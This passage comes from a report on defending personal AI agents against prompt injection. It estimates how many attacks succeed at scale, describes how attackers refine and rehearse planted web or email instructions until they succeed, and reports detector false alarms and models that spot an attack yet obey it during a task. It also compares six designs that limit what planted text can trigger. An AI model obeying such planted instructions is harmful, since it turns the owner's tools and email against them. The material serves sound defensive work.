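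Even a 1% failure rate can mean successful attacks every day if many people install the agent. If 200,000 installations each read 50 outside messages a day, and one message in 10,000 is hostile, they read 10 million messages a day in total, including 1,000 attacks. The test result is therefore compatible with up to 10 successful attacks a day.

More testing lowers the bound slowly. To show with the same confidence that this population would suffer no more than one success a year, the developer would need about 1.1 million clean trials, which would cost about $180,000 at the price assumed above.

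The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that owners will face. A developer who runs 30 attacks ten times each gets 300 results but learns about only 30 attacks.

### Attackers who keep trying

Real attackers can also rewrite a failed attack and try again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected planted instructions from live websites and tested them on agents that browse the web. The unchanged instructions succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. The researchers then built a system that used each failure to revise the text. Its revised attacks succeeded in 78.79% of cases on average, and in 95.41% against the most vulnerable agent.

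Those percentages count a case as a success if any attempt within the limit worked, so they are not the chance that a single message will succeed. But an attacker can install a free agent, rehearse in private and send only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. If the 1,000 daily attacks in the example were all rehearsed and half succeeded, the attacker would have 500 successes a day instead of 10.

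That case is pessimistic because many real attackers are probably less persistent, and participants in the competition could see the whole conversation they were trying to hijack, which a stranger normally can't. But the 1% bound offers no protection against attackers who rehearse.

A filter that looks for planted instructions would stop some attacks, but hostile messages are so rare that most alarms would be false. The best detector in *BrowseSafe++* caught about 98% of attacked pages and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean ones. If it did equally well on the messages in the example, it would raise about 135 false alarms for each real attack. GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector, wrongly flagged 14.32% of the same clean pages, which would mean about seven false alarms a day for each owner. Chen and colleagues also found that some models detected an attack when prompted to look for one, but followed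 the instructions in the same attack while doing a task. Brauchler claims that testers at his company, NCC Group, have bypassed every such filter they have faced, though the company sells the redesign he recommends instead.

### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

A small team can't ensure safety by testing, so it should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm they do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

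| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results | Anything not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned email | An agent that reacts to what it reads |
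| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item and gives a restricted answer | Make its own item look relevant | Jobs that can't be split up |
| Two models | One model uses tools but sees only placeholders; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the value behind a placeholder | Simplicity, since the harness must manage both |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, which then handles the data | Change the content the program handles | Flexibility in cases the program didn't foresee |
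| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Answers that use every detail of the request |

The last design mainly protects a business from its customers, for instance when one tries to talk a sales chatbot into a huge discount. The others are more relevant to a personal agent.

Brauchler works through an example similar to the website owner's. To find urgent email, the main agent gives each message to a separate sub-agent that has no tools. The sub-agent may return only "true" or "false", and ordinary code checks that it has returned nothing else. The worst outcome of a thief's email is then its being marked as urgent. A sandbox alone would not provide this protection, because the agent would still have access to her email.

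This design would have interrupted her original request, though. She asked the assistant to look into whatever it found, and it ran a disk check because of an email. With the stricter design, it would only tell her that her hosting company had sent something urgent, and she would read the message and ask for the disk check herself. The extra step would take her perhaps a minute, and it would prevent any email from making the assistant run a command.

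These limits apply only to an agent that has read untrusted text, so the owner could give the agent wider powers in a separate conversation that contains only her own instructions. The harness would have to keep outside text from reaching that conversation through the agent's notes, or a malicious email could still affect later work.

### Objections to the review

Many people want an agent because it can do almost anything. Steinberger told GitHub that balancing convenience against safe defaults was often "a hard game". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend agents for specific jobs instead. A developer who wants to build another OpenClaw will probably reject that advice, but could still restrict email reading by default and let owners knowingly loosen the restriction.

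A checklist can also make people too confident. OpenClaw had a trust model and a built-in security audit by April 2026, yet Pirch and colleagues found "blatant gaps" between its documented security plans and its code. The audit checked for a risky command but recognised only one way of writing it. A team could complete all nine steps and still miss a fault like the January takeover, which was hard to spot without an experienced attacker. The review also wouldn't cover a malicious skill that a stranger uploads the following month. The developer should therefore publish what the team tested, on which date and with which model and settings, because users would learn much less from a "security reviewed" badge.

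Small teams also compete with rivals who skip safety review. Auto-GPT appeared two weeks after GPT-4, and Richards might have lost the chance to be first by waiting for a review. An eight-day wait probably matters less for most projects, because hardly anybody is watching yet. Small teams can save time by copying one another. Pirch and colleagues found that four open agents each had only some of the available protections, and that combining them would improve security without new research. But free tools can't stop a rival from gaining users by offering fewer prompts and broader access.

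### Do small teams do more when someone helps?

Some evidence suggests that paid maintainers do more security work, but it concerns open-source software in general. Tidelift (2024), a company that arranges payment for maintainers, found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to carry out important security and maintenance work. The survey covered 400 maintainers, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. Among paid maintainers, 75% ran automated analysis of their code, compared with 59% of unpaid ones, and 70% provided fixes or advice for vulnerabilities, compared with 54%. These gaps are only about 30% in relative terms, so the 55% figure must depend on other practices or a different calculation. Sponsors may also choose projects that are already well run, and Tidelift has an obvious interest in showing that payment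 works.

Open source maintainers lack guidance as well as money. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands*, 54% wanted help understanding new security standards and 47% wanted payment for meeting them.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund offers both. GitHub reports that 99% of the 67 projects in the fund's third session finished with GitHub's main security features switched on. The features were already free, so the $10,000 grants probably paid for the maintainers' time and attention. But GitHub doesn't report how many projects had the features on beforehand, and it ties the funding to verified improvements. Participants in the first three sessions also found and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, which is a stronger sign of real work.

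Nasiko, a team building software for agents, reported a similar benefit from the fourth session. It told GitHub that it had tightened control over outside components and better understood prompt injection and untrusted agents. This is the team's own account, and it is unclear from this whether the team had tested an agent against planted instructions.
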